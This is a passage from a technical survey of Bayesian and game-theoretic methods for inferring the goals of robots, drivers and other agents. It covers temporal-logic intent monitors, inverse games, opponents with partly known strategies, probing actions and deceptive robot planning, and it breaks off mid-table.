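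*Temporal Logic-Based Intent Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2023) splits the inference into two levels. The lower level estimates which labelled region the agent will reach next, using shortest paths and noisy rationality as before. The upper level updates only when the agent arrives at a region. It stores a probability for every pair of a hypothesis and a state of that hypothesis's automaton, so it can represent, for example, an 80% probability that the agent is on a particular patrol and that the oven is its next stop.

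This also allows recurring missions such as □◇a ∧ □◇b, which the earlier monitor excluded. No finite observation can confirm such a formula, but an agent pursuing it is more likely to make some next moves than others, which is enough to compare the formula with other candidates using Bayes' rule.

Noisy rationality requires a cost, and the total cost of an endless patrol is infinite. The 2023 paper offers three ways round this:

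- *Discounted cost* multiplies the cost of the j-th move by λʲ, for some λ between 0 and 1.
- *Cost-to-epoch* counts only the moves up to the first accepting state.
- *Blended cost* counts those moves in full and adds the discounted cost of everything after them.

Discounting future costs can change the predictions completely. Consider a mission to stay at p₁ for some finite time and then alternate between p₁ and p₂ forever, where each crossing costs 10. The automaton has three states: waiting at p₁, at p₂, and back at p₁, which is accepting. With λ = 0.5, the discounted cost from the waiting state is 0, because the agent can delay the crossings until discounting makes their cost negligible. Leaving now costs 20, made up of 10 for the first crossing and a discounted 10 for the rest. At β = 1, an agent that compares 20 with 0 leaves with a probability of about two in a billion per step, although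 the mission requires it to leave eventually.

Under cost-to-epoch, the waiting state has a cost of 20, which is 10 for crossing to p₂ and 10 for crossing back. Waiting adds nothing and keeps the remaining cost at 20, while leaving adds 10 now and 10 later. Both options total 20, so the agent leaves with probability 0.5 at each step, whatever the value of β. This is more sensible, but it means that the model can't use how long an agent waits to infer its goal.

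### The default hypothesis and the THÖR roles

The 2023 monitor adds a default hypothesis whose automaton accepts every sequence of regions. If an agent does something that no other hypothesis allows, all the probability moves to the default, which indicates that the monitor can't explain the behaviour. When a more specific hypothesis fits, the default normally ends up less probable, for the same reason that "true" does under the size principle. For example, if there are six regions and the default treats the five other than the current one as equally probable next stops, it gives each a probability of 0.2. The hypothesis that the agent patrols in a fixed order gives the correct next stop a probability of 1, so each correct visit multiplies its odds against the default by 5.

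This is how an ordinary Bayesian update would work, but the update rule printed in the paper also divides by the total probability of all the successor states that match the observed region. Taken literally, that rule would keep costs from affecting the comparison between hypotheses, and only an outright violation would count against one. In the published results, however, inefficient routes did lower the probability of the true role, so the software presumably uses a different rule.

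Once an agent violates a hypothesized goal, that goal's probability drops to 0 and stays there unless the designer allows for changes of intent. If a person on a fixed patrol steps into a region outside it even once, the true hypothesis is permanently ruled out. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan suggest adding a small probability of restarting any mission at each step, which would let the true hypothesis recover.

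Tests of the monitor used more than 600 paths from the THÖR dataset. Visitors walked among four regions in any order, a laboratory worker visited three regions in a fixed order, and a utility worker moved between two. The monitor received the correct formula for each role, either alone or with three or ten formulas for random patrols as distractors. The true role was the most probable hypothesis in every case, though less clearly so with more distractors. When the only specific hypothesis was wrong, the default hypothesis became the most probable, as intended.

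The monitor also predicted the next three regions the agent would visit. The hypothesis stays the same throughout each simulated run, unlike in the 2021 method. The predictions were accurate for the two kinds of worker but less so for visitors. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan attribute this to the visitors' inefficient routes, but a role that allows more choices of where to go is also harder to recognise and predict. If a visitor is equally likely to go to any of three other regions, each visit multiplies the odds against the default by only 1.7. Monitoring and prediction together took under a second on average.

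Formulas that describe several stages are also useful for problems without maps. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for recognising LTLf goals in planning problems where an action can have several possible outcomes. Earlier methods assumed that a goal describes only the final state and that each action always has the same effect.

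### How efficient is the agent?

All these posteriors depend on β, which the observer usually has to guess. In the corridor, each step multiplies the odds by e^(2β), so the effect of an error in β grows quickly.

Suppose the monitor assumes β = 3 but the robot behaves as if β were 0.5. A robot heading for b then takes its first step left 27% of the time. When it does, the monitor multiplies the odds for ◇a by e⁶, about 403, and assigns 99.8% probability to the wrong goal. With the right β, its posterior for ◇a would be 73%. The opposite mistake makes the monitor slow to identify the goal. If it assumes β = 0.1 and the robot's true β is 3, a first step left raises its posterior for ◇a to only 55%, when 99.8% would be justified.

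One remedy is to infer β together with the goal. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, put a prior on β (which they call α) and allow the goal to change with a small probability at each step. When a new position arrives, the program computes the position's probability under each goal by averaging over the current belief about β. It then updates the beliefs about the goal and β.

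They compared four versions on 500 simulated paths across a map with 45 candidate goals. The agent chose a new goal every 30 to 100 steps, and its true β changed at the same time to a value between 0.1 and 30. The versions with a fixed β set it to 4. The third column shows how often the agent was in the area to which the program assigned the highest probability, averaged over the next 20 steps.

| Version | Average probability given to the true goal | Correct position predictions | Time per step |
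|---|---|---|---|
| fixed goal, fixed β | 0.17 | 33% | 1.39 ms |
| fixed goal, β inferred | 0.16 | 34% | 1.59 ms |
| changing goal, fixed β | 0.31 | 55% | 1.49 ms |
| changing goal, β inferred | 0.34 | 61% | 1.67 ms |

Most of the improvement came from allowing the goal to change. Inferring β helped a little when the program allowed for such changes and hardly at all when it didn't, because a program that assumes a single goal can't distinguish a change of goal from erratic movement. Even the best version assigned the true goal an average probability of only 34%. That is far better than the 2% from guessing among 45 goals, but a robot that acted only on the most probable goal would often be wrong.

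In a separate test, Yin and colleagues fixed β at 8 when the true value was 2. The inferred goal switched back and forth between consecutive steps, but it stayed stable when they inferred β instead of fixing it.

### When none of the hypotheses is right

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses being considered, even if none of them is the true goal. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), standard methods use a person's behaviour to choose among the hypotheses without checking whether the right one is included.

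Suppose the corridor robot guards cells 1 and 2 by walking back and forth between them, while the observer considers only ◇a and ◇b. Without mixing, the posterior for ◇a alternates between 88% and 50% as long as the robot does this. The observer cannot tell from these numbers that both hypotheses are wrong.

The likelihoods show that both goals fit the robot's movement poorly, but the posterior doesn't, because it compares hypotheses only with one another. Each round trip has a probability of 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 under either goal, but 0.25 if the robot moves at random. If the observer adds random movement as a third hypothesis with an equal prior, that hypothesis reaches a posterior of 97% after five round trips. Random movement is also a wrong description of a guard, but it makes the observer's predictions suitably vague.

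Random movement is the same as β = 0, so an observer who infers β has this safeguard. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats β as a measure of confidence in the model, not of how rational the person is. A person may act sensibly and still look erratic, for instance by walking round a spill that the robot's sensors can't detect. The inferred β then falls, the predictions spread out, and the robot keeps a greater distance.

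β takes time to fall. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) examines how long a predictor takes to detect that its model has stopped working, using two values, β = 0 and β = 1. In a long corridor with ◇a as the only hypothesis, each step toward a multiplies the odds for β = 1 by 1.76, and each step away divides them by 4.19. Suppose the odds start even, and a person takes ten steps toward a and then turns round for a reason the model doesn't include. The odds are then 288 to 1, and four steps away bring them back to about even. During those four steps, the robot's predictions are confident and wrong. Two people walking toward each other can cover several metres in that time, so a robot can't rely on this adjustment alone to prevent a collision.

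Inferring both the goal and β requires tracking every combination of the two. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) does this with samples that a graphics processor can handle in parallel, making it fast enough for a moving robot.

A low β describes random errors, but people also deviate from the optimal path in consistent ways. If someone always goes by the window for the view, their path will look like a poor match for their true goal every day. Masters and Sardina showed in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that leading cost-based methods give counter-intuitive results even when an agent is only slightly inefficient.

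Some recent systems replace the assumption about costs with data on how agents actually move. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations that may be inefficient or biased, then scores a partial path by how well each policy explains it. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) learns typical paths with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. For each goal, the model generates paths that agree with what the observer has seen so far, and Bayes' rule weights the results. On the ambiguous early part of a path, *WoRD* continued to treat several goals as plausible where other methods became overconfident or settled on one. Both approaches need examples of movement toward every candidate goal, whereas an observer who specifies goals as formulas needs only a map and can add "visit the store room, then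 the exit" without having seen anyone do it.

### Agents that hide their goals

So far we have assumed that the agent does not care whether it is being watched. In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered write that the designer of a goal recognition system has to make assumptions about, among other things, whether the agent knows it is being observed and whether it is cooperative or adversarial.

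An agent that knows the observer's model can use it to mislead the observer. If the corridor robot wants to reach b but first steps left, the observer becomes 88% confident in ◇a. This detour adds only two moves to the robot's path. When the robot steps back to cell 2, the odds return to even.

An agent can often hide its goal without taking a longer route. Suppose an open grid has two possible goals, both ten rows ahead of the agent, one five columns to the left and the other five columns to the right. If the agent can move only along rows and columns, walking ten rows straight ahead and then turning is as short as any other route. By symmetry, each step straight ahead is equally probable under both goals for any β, so the posterior for each goal stays at 50% for the first ten of the fifteen moves.

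An observer can include deception among the hypotheses, but then an honest agent's actions also become weaker evidence of its goal. Suppose half of all robots heading for b first step left to mislead the observer, and the rest follow the usual model. A first step left then has probability 0.56 under ◇b instead of 0.119, and the posterior probability of ◇a after that step is 61% instead of 88%.

The experiments mostly concern agents that don't conceal their goals. In *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025) call the observer the "adversary" and estimate where the agent is going, how large the target area is and when the agent means to arrive. Their program maintains many weighted guesses, predicts the path each implies, and raises the weight of those that match the agent's observed movement. It identified goals quickly and accurately,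 but only for agents that steered directly toward the goal apart from small disturbances. They leave for future work controllers that conceal the goal. Other researchers have studied policies that agents can use for concealment, which make their paths as unpredictable as possible or put a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn from them.

Yin and colleagues note that methods that assume an agent has a single fixed goal often fail when the agent is deceptive. Allowing for changes of goal helps an observer correct its inference once the agent stops pretending, but it can't reveal the true goal before then.

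### Agents that respond to one another

When two cars approach a junction, each driver's path depends on the other's. A driver who slows down may be preparing to turn or letting the other car pass, and a method that ignores the other car can't distinguish the two. Inverse games address this by treating the observed behaviour as the solution of a game in which some of the players' objectives are unknown, then finding objectives that would lead to that behaviour. The solution is typically a Nash equilibrium, as in rational synthesis, but the objectives are expressed as costs instead of formulas.

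Many inverse-game methods return a single estimate of the agents' objectives, the one that makes the observations most probable. Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024) argue in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* that this makes a robot overconfident. Before an oncoming car reaches the junction, its path fits turning left and going straight about equally well. The estimate is then close to arbitrary, but the robot plans as if it were certain. A posterior distribution over objectives would keep both possibilities, but computing one directly requires solving many games for every new observation.

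Liu and colleagues avoid this by solving the games during training. Their system works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the observed paths into a probability distribution over a hidden variable z.
2. A second network converts each sample of z into a possible objective, such as the point the other driver wants to reach.
3. A game solver computes how both players would behave if that were the objective.
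4. Training adjusts the networks until the computed paths resemble the observed ones, while keeping the distribution of z close to a fixed standard one.

The training data don't have to include the drivers' real objectives. After training, the robot doesn't need the solver. It samples z and converts the samples into objectives, and 1,000 samples take about 7 milliseconds.

In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) report results for 1,500 simulated encounters at a junction where the other car was equally likely to turn left across the robot's path or go straight. They counted a collision whenever the two cars came closer together than in any run where the robot knew the other driver's goal. The table shows collision rates for the encounters in which the other car turned left.

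| What the robot plans for | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| the whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| the most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| the best-fitting goal, search started at random | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| the best-fitting goal, search started from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| a goal drawn from the prior, ignoring the other car's path | 17.83% | 7.59% |

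In the dangerous case, where the other car arrives first, choosing the best-fitting goal was hardly better than ignoring the other car's path. The percentages in that column match 0, 1, 22, 21 and 23 collisions in 129 encounters. The difference between the Bayesian methods and the rest is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 collisions could easily be chance, and the true rate behind the 0.0% could easily be 1%.

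Jain and colleagues also gave the system a camera image. In one simulation, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so colour stood in for turn signals. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0% with the image and 1.57% without it. In another simulation, colour did not indicate direction, but trucks were never allowed to turn left. The image let the robot recognise at once that a truck would go straight, so it made fewer unnecessary swerves.

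An agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal its objective. In a highway simulation, one car follows another in a single lane, and the system infers the rear driver's desired speed. If that speed is lower than the front car's, the posterior narrows to the correct value. If it is higher, the rear driver is stuck behind the front car and behaves the same way whatever the exact value, so the posterior correctly stays broad and close to the prior. A single estimate couldn't express this uncertainty.

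In all these simulations, the other drivers chose their paths by solving the same kind of game that the method assumes, and their mix of goals matched the training data. So the results show that keeping a whole posterior helps when the model is right, but not whether it helps with human drivers, who may not play an equilibrium at all.

The inferred quantities are also simpler than a logical formula. In the junction tests, the system inferred a point that the driver wanted to reach, and on the highway, it inferred a preferred speed. Neither a point nor a speed can express a goal such as "collect the parcel, then go to the exit, and never use the ramp". The logic-based monitors can express such goals, but they treat the observed agent as if no other agent were moving. In 2021, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan listed intents that govern several agents as a subject for future work.

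*Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) takes a different approach to inverse games. It measures how far the observed behaviour is from satisfying the mathematical conditions for optimality, and uses that distance to update a Gaussian belief about each player's objective. The updates are simple enough to run as often as the robot adjusts its controls.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) drops the assumption that the players know one another's objectives. Each player has its own estimates of the others' objectives, which may be wrong, and the observer infers these estimates along with the objectives themselves. For example, a driver might brake hard because she wrongly expects another car to cut in. An observer who assumes the driver knows the other car's plans would conclude that she is in no hurry and predict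 that she will also drive slowly on an empty road. The observer sometimes cannot recover a driver's estimates, because a driver who would act the same way whatever she believed about the other car gives no sign of her beliefs.

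## Choosing a strategy against a partly known opponent

An agent that has watched another agent for a while usually has partial knowledge of it. Treating the other agent as a pure adversary wastes that knowledge, while planning only for its most probable goal ignores its other possible goals. Some recent methods combine game solving with inference to avoid both mistakes.

*Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent* (Asta and Avni, 2026) gives the example of a car about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The first car has to wait if the oncoming car goes straight on, but can go if it turns right.

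Suppose the driver's belief is the set {straight on, right}. A good strategy then has to work in both cases, for example by waiting until the oncoming car has passed or turned. It is certain to succeed as long as the true behaviour is in the set. If the belief is instead a probability distribution with 0.9 on "right", turning at once succeeds with probability 0.9. The set doesn't include probabilities, so a driver who has only the set has no reason to prefer a 0.9 chance of success to a 0.1 chance.

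A set of hypotheses shrinks only when an observation contradicts one of them, while Bayes' rule can shift probabilities after every observation. The difference narrows when each hypothesis predicts every move with certainty, because the likelihoods are then all 0 or 1, and Bayes' rule deletes the contradicted hypotheses and rescales the others. The noisy-rationality model instead gives inefficient moves a positive probability, so it seldom rules out a goal.

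### A detour that exposes the opponent

In Asta and Avni's games, the opponent follows one of k strategies. The agent knows all k but not which one the opponent is using. Each strategy is memoryless and prescribes exactly one move at every vertex the opponent owns. Their example is a delivery robot that joins a warehouse where another robot is already working. The new robot knows that the other always takes a direct path to its next package, but not which package that is.

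In the first example, the opponent follows one of two strategies, Red or Blue. The agent starts at v0 and wants to reach the target t. The agent loses if the token enters s.

| Agent's move from v0 | If the opponent follows Red | If the opponent follows Blue |
|---|---|---|
| to v2 | the token goes to t | the token goes to s |
| to v3 | the token goes to s | the token goes to t |
| to v1 | the token returns to v0 by the lower route | the token returns to v0 by the upper route |

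The agent risks losing if it goes straight to v2 or v3. If it goes to v1 first, the opponent's reply reveals the opponent's strategy. The agent is then back at v0 and can choose v2 against Red or v3 against Blue, so it is certain to win. Against an unrestricted adversary, the agent would have no winning strategy, because the adversary could reply like Red at v1 and like Blue afterwards.

The agent's best move at v0 depends on what it has learned about the opponent, so Asta and Avni pair each vertex with the set of opponent strategies not yet ruled out. The vertex v0 appears in the pairs (v0, {Red, Blue}), (v0, {Red}) and (v0, {Blue}), and the agent can make a different move in each. Each opponent move removes from the set every strategy that prescribes a different move. The result is an ordinary turn-based game on these pairs, in which the agent needs to remember only the current pair.

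### Fewer positions than it seems

A game with n vertices and k strategies has n × 2ᵏ pairs of a vertex and a set of strategies, or 1,024 pairs per vertex when k is ten, so solving the game on all of them can take exponential time. Asta and Avni prove, however, that deciding whether the agent wins is NP-complete, even for parity goals, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

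The problem is no harder than that because any single strategy for the agent leads to only a few of the sets. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, a play can branch only where the opponent moves and its remaining strategies disagree. Each remaining strategy prescribes one move, so the branches split the set into parts that don't overlap. Four strategies might split into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and then into single strategies, making seven sets including the original. In general, k strategies give at most 2k − 1 sets, or 19 for ten strategies. A winning strategy is therefore short enough to write down and check quickly, although finding it may take much longer.

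Asta and Avni show that the problem is NP-hard by translating a standard logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause, where a clause is a condition such as "x or not y or z". In the game, the agent sets the variables one at a time, and each of the opponent's possible strategies corresponds to one clause. The opponent moves to the agent's target as soon as the agent chooses a value that satisfies the clause for the opponent's strategy. The agent doesn't know which clause that is, so it is sure to win only if its choices satisfy all of them. An efficient algorithm for these games would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible unless P = NP.

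The problem stays in NP for reachability goals if the opponent can choose a new strategy at certain points, as a warehouse robot does when it drops off one package and goes to fetch another. If a strategy may allow several moves at the same vertex, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder. A robot on a warehouse grid often has such a choice of moves, because many routes to the same package are equally short. For comparison, general games in which a player can't fully observe the state require exponential time in the worst case, even for safety goals.

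### Strategies with known probabilities

Sometimes the agent can't be certain of winning. In another of Asta and Avni's examples, the agent has two options and no detour available. Each option wins against one of the opponent's two strategies and loses against the other. If the opponent is equally likely to use either strategy, the agent wins with probability 0.5 whichever option it chooses.

Information can still help when it is incomplete. In a game with three possible strategies, Red has probability 1/2, Blue 1/3 and Green 1/6. A detour exposes Blue but doesn't separate Red from Green. The agent should take it and then:

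- if the opponent turns out to be following Blue, choose the move that beats Blue;
- otherwise, choose the move that beats Red, which now has a posterior probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4.

The agent wins against Blue and Red and loses against Green, so its probability of winning is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

For larger games, Asta and Avni reduce the problem to an integer linear program, in which a solver chooses whole-number values for the variables to maximise a linear quantity. Here every variable is 0 or 1 and records whether, against strategy g, the token is on vertex u at step i. The constraints are:

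1. The token starts at v0 and follows edges of the graph. On the opponent's vertices, it follows the edge that g prescribes.
2. As long as the plays against two strategies have been identical, the agent must make the same move in both, because it can't yet tell the strategies apart.

The solver maximises the total probability of the opponent strategies against which the token reaches the target. Plays of n × k steps are long enough, because the agent gains nothing by revisiting a vertex unless it has ruled out another opponent strategy since its last visit. The program has polynomial size, but solving it can take exponential time.

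If nobody knows how likely each opponent strategy is, the agent can randomise. In the example with two options, tossing a coin wins with probability 0.5 whichever strategy the opponent follows. Asta and Avni also give an algorithm for finding the best random strategy, which solves each later choice as a separate worst case. For one game with six opponent strategies, it gives a guaranteed winning probability of 7/12, or about 0.583, which they call optimal. That figure is too low, because an opponent strategy fixed at the start can't be the worst case at every later choice. With the payoffs in their example, changing the agent's probabilities at its first choice and one later choice raises the guarantee above 0.59.

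### Which assumptions will the environment keep?

In Asta and Avni's games, a single move can rule out a strategy, but no finite observation can show whether the environment will satisfy a recurrence property.

Krishna and colleagues study this problem for GR(1) goals, which require the agent to meet its guarantees only if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. They build a library of "graceful" strategies, with one strategy for each subset of the assumptions. A vacuum-cleaning robot in a flat with three doors, with one assumption per door, therefore needs eight strategies. Each strategy fulfils as many guarantees as possible when only the assumptions in its subset hold. Building the library takes time exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, while the obvious alternative takes doubly exponential time.

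As the robot works, a monitor for each door keeps a score between 0 and 1 and a decay rate α. At each step when the door is open, the monitor resets the score to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ below 1. At each step when the door is closed, it multiplies the score by 1 − α. The score therefore falls while the door stays closed, but it falls more slowly if the door has been open more often.

For a door that opens every tenth step, with α starting at 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the monitor behaves as follows:

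| Openings so far | Decay rate α | Score just before the next opening | Steps for the score to halve if the door never opens again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.04 | about 2 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.57 | about 11 |
| 50 | 0.0026 | 0.98 | about 270 |
| 100 | 0.000013 | 0.9999 | about 52,000 |

The score converges to 1 if the door keeps opening at bounded intervals and to 0 if it stops opening for good. But α never rises again, so after 100 openings the monitor takes a very long time to detect that the door has jammed, as the last column shows.

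### From scores to a random choice

The agent needs to estimate, for each set of assumptions, the probability that exactly those assumptions will hold. It takes the lowest score inside the set and subtracts either the highest score outside it or γ = 1/ln(3 + t), whichever is larger, where t is the number of steps so far. It converts the difference d into a weight, (1 + d)/(1 − d), and divides that by the sum of all the weights. The empty set has its own formula, based on a separate monitor for whether any door opens.

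Suppose that after 100 steps the kitchen door has a score of 0.9, the bedroom door has 0.2, and the monitor for "any door" has 0.95. The probabilities are then about 0.82 for the kitchen door only, 0.15 for both doors, 0.03 for the bedroom door only, and 0.01 for neither. On each of its turns, the agent draws a strategy from the library with these probabilities and makes the move that strategy prescribes.

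These numbers are probabilities for drawing strategies, not Bayesian posteriors. Krishna and colleagues don't use a prior over the sets of assumptions or a model of how probable each observation is under each set. They choose formulas that give the right answer in the limit, but other formulas with the same limit would give different numbers at step 100. So the 0.82 doesn't mean that in 82% of such cases only the kitchen door will keep opening. A Bayesian version would need assumptions about how long doors usually stay closed, which the method is designed to avoid.

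### What the convergence theorem requires

According to the theorem, the agent's choice of strategy converges with probability 1 to the one prepared for the assumptions that really hold, if two conditions are met. First, as long as the agent leaves the environment able to fulfil all the assumptions, the agent's strategy must not affect which of them hold infinitely often. Second, for each strategy of the agent, the time between successive occurrences of each assumption that holds infinitely often must have an upper limit, though the agent doesn't have to know it.

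Together these conditions rule out an adversary that opens a door only when the robot is far away. They may also rule out harmless environments, such as a flat where people open the bedroom door only when they hear the robot outside, because the robot's behaviour then affects which assumptions hold. The time limit matters for the monitor too. If λ = 0.9 and a door stays closed 20% longer each time, it still opens infinitely often, but its score eventually falls almost to 0 before every opening. Krishna and colleagues prove that the monitor also works for some delays that grow more slowly than exponentially.

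The proof must account for a circular dependency in which the agent's moves affect which assumptions occur, the occurrences change the scores, and the scores determine the agent's next moves. An agent that kept switching strategies might never follow one long enough for the environment to fulfil an assumption. The term γ prevents this by limiting how large any weight can become. Because γ shrinks slowly enough, with probability 1 the agent infinitely often follows one strategy for as many steps in a row as the environment needs.

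The theorem applies only to the part of the game where the play eventually stays. Early on, the agent may draw the wrong strategy and go somewhere it can't return from. For instance, if the robot rolls down a step into a room with no ramp, convergence only means that it will clean as well as possible from there.

A simpler method, without randomness, would be to try the strategies in turn for longer and longer periods. In the matching-pennies game described earlier, Eve could alternate between periods of showing heads and periods of showing tails, each one round longer than the last. If Adam shows tails at bounded intervals, Eve matches him infinitely often. But she spends about half her time showing heads even if Adam never does, and her matches come in bursts that are further and further apart.

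### Tests of the adaptive method

Krishna and colleagues compared their program, Grace, with an implementation of the doubly exponential alternative on 12 small benchmarks, including models of lifts and schedulers. The game graphs had between 12 and 54 vertices, with two or three assumptions and the same number of guarantees. Grace was faster on eight benchmarks, mostly the larger ones. On the hardest, it took 46 minutes, while the alternative exceeded its one-hour limit. When the lift model grew from two assumptions and two guarantees to three of each, Grace's running time increased 44-fold and the alternative's 162-fold. Grace's method therefore scales better, but 46 minutes is still slow for a graph of at most 54 vertices.

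They also simulated environments that behaved arbitrarily for a while and then consistently fulfilled a fixed set of assumptions. After an average of 72 to 274 steps, depending on the benchmark, the probability of drawing the right strategy rose above 0.99 and stayed there. The printed formulas can't produce this result. When only one of two assumptions holds, even perfect scores of 1 and 0 give the right strategy a probability of only about 0.94 at step 274. Because γ shrinks logarithmically, the probability wouldn't pass 0.99 until about step 7 × 10²⁰. The software presumably uses a much smaller γ or none. If so, the simulations show that the monitors quickly identify the right set of assumptions, but the simulations don't test the exact strategy in the theorem.

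### Paying to find out what the other agent wants

The vacuum robot learns about the doors as a by-product of its work. An agent can also choose an action in order to learn from the opponent's reply, as with the detour to v1. Chinchali, Livingston and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-objective optimal control for proactive decision making with temporal logic models*, call such an action a probe and weigh its cost against the information it provides.

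In one of their examples, a robot car carries medical supplies through a war zone with another car behind it. The car behind may be an ordinary civilian, a surveillance car or a pursuer. Chinchali and colleagues describe each possibility as an intent model, which consists of a formula and an MDP whose transitions depend on both cars' actions. The formulas use temporal operators with time limits, so a finite exchange always settles them:

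- The civilian's formula is "true", which allows any behaviour.
- The surveillance car's formula requires it to be within a certain number of lanes of the robot soon after each lane change.
- The pursuer's formula requires it to be in the same lane as the robot soon after each lane change.

The method assumes the other driver chooses a strategy that maximises the probability of satisfying its own formula. The robot probes by changing lanes, waits until the time limit, and records which formulas the other car's response satisfied. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each intent.

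Recording only which formulas were satisfied makes planning much easier. With four lanes, the two cars can be in 16 joint positions, so an exchange of five steps could produce 16⁵, or over a million, records of positions. Only two of the three formulas can fail, so there are four possible records of satisfied formulas. A plan for two probes with three possible actions specifies a first action and a second action for each record, so the planner can compare all 3 × 3⁴ = 243 plans.

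This simplification may also distort the probabilities. The update treats the formulas as independent and multiplies their probabilities, but a car that moves into the robot's lane to satisfy the pursuer's formula may automatically satisfy the surveillance car's formula too. Counting the two results as separate evidence can make the robot overconfident.

### When is a probe worth its cost?

The robot's reward for each action is the reduction in its uncertainty, measured as entropy, minus the action's weighted cost. Entropy is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when one is certain.

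Suppose the robot thinks the other car is equally likely to be a pursuer or a civilian. If the robot changes lanes as a probe, a pursuer follows with probability 0.9, and a civilian happens to make the same move with probability 0.2. The probe reduces the expected uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.60 bits, a gain of 0.40 bits. This exceeds the weighted penalty for probing if that penalty is 0.15, as in one of the experiments, so the robot probes. Once the robot is 98% sure that the car is a pursuer, it expects another probe to gain only 0.04 bits, so it stops probing.

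This reward depends on how confident the robot is about what kind of driver it faces, regardless of how useful that knowledge is. A probe that separates two kinds of harmless driver can earn as much as one that separates a harmless driver from an attacker. The robot may also stop probing while there is still a 2% chance of a disastrous mistake. To prevent this, the designer would have to include the consequences of mistakes in the reward.

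Chinchali and colleagues prove that the probability of the true intent converges to 1 if the true model is among the candidates and the robot keeps using probes that separate it from every alternative. A probe separates two models if some outcome has a different probability under each. Such a probe may not exist, as they discuss in their earlier *Simultaneous Model Identification and Task Satisfaction*. They call two models distinguishable in probability if the robot can act so that the other agent can't be sure of satisfying both formulas. A surveillance car that always stays in the robot's own lane can satisfy the pursuer's formula as well as its own, so the robot can't tell from the formulas alone that it isn't a pursuer. The 2016 paper also requires that every state be reachable from every other, since otherwise the opponent could keep the robot away from the places where a probe would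 work.

### Results with pedestrians and merging cars

Chinchali and colleagues tested the method in simulation. A robot cart had to merge at a busy roundabout, where a pedestrian was either cautious or daring. The cart could signal that it was safe to cross, signal that it was unsafe, or give no signal. "Safe" was the most informative signal, but it was also the most heavily penalized because it risked causing an accident. The cart used it at first, while heavy traffic prevented it from merging anyway. It switched to "unsafe" when the traffic cleared, and stopped signalling once it had merged and was confident of the pedestrian's type, which it correctly identified as cautious. The researchers took thresholds for traffic density and distance from recordings of carts and pedestrians at Stanford University, but simulated the pedestrian's replies.

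Another test used a driver who didn't exactly match any of the robot's candidate models. Two cars had to swap lanes on a motorway, and the robot considered five models of the other driver, three hurried and two passive. The hurried drivers wanted to be 1.05, 1.09 or 1.20 times as far along the road as the robot. The simulated driver's true factor was 1.10. The robot gave the highest probability to 1.09, slowed down to let the other car pass, and changed lanes safely. This suggests that the robot can cope with small errors in the model, since 1.09 and 1.10 describe almost the same driver. The test doesn't show what would happen with a driver who behaved unlike all five candidates.

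In a version of the car-following task, the robot used reinforcement learning to learn when to probe. As the penalty for probing increased, it probed less and still identified the true intent, but with less confidence. It learned faster when its reward depended on how close its belief was to the truth instead of on how certain it was. But that reward can only be computed in a simulator where the true intent is known.

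### Opponents with a wrong belief about the agent

The opponent may also be trying to infer the agent's goal. In *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) study games in which the opponent wants to stop the agent but doesn't know its formula. A hypergame is a game in which the players have different views of the game they are playing.

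In one example, a robot has to visit A and C on a grid without visiting B before C. An observer can place a trap in one of several cells. The observer doesn't know the full task and assumes the robot is heading for A, B or C. It infers which one from the robot's recent moves and sets the trap accordingly.

If the robot knows how the observer makes this inference, it can use its moves to influence where the trap goes. It might first walk toward B to draw the trap there, then turn toward A. To find the best deception, Li and colleagues build an MDP whose states record the position, the robot's progress on its formula, the observer's current hypothesis and the relevant part of the history. For each hypothesis, they compute how the observer would act if that hypothesis were true. They include these actions in the transition probabilities, so an ordinary algorithm can find the robot's best strategy.

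This works only if the robot correctly models how the observer updates its hypothesis and acts on it. Li and colleagues therefore add a statistical test that compares the probability of the observer's actions under the robot's model with their probability under the observed frequencies. Suppose the model predicts that in a certain state the observer puts the trap near A with probability 0.8 and near B with probability 0.2. If the observer has put the trap near each of them 10 times in 20 visits to that state, the test statistic is about 8.9. This exceeds 5.99, the usual 5% threshold when two probabilities have been estimated, so the robot receives a warning that its strategy may no longer work. However, the robot may enter a trap before it has collected enough observations for the test to warn it.

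### If the opponent departs from the model

The table compares the methods by what remains of each assurance when the opponent behaves in a way its model excludes.

| Method | Assurance | Main assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta and Avni, set of strategies | certain success, where a winning strategy exists | the opponent follows one of the k strategies throughout | none |
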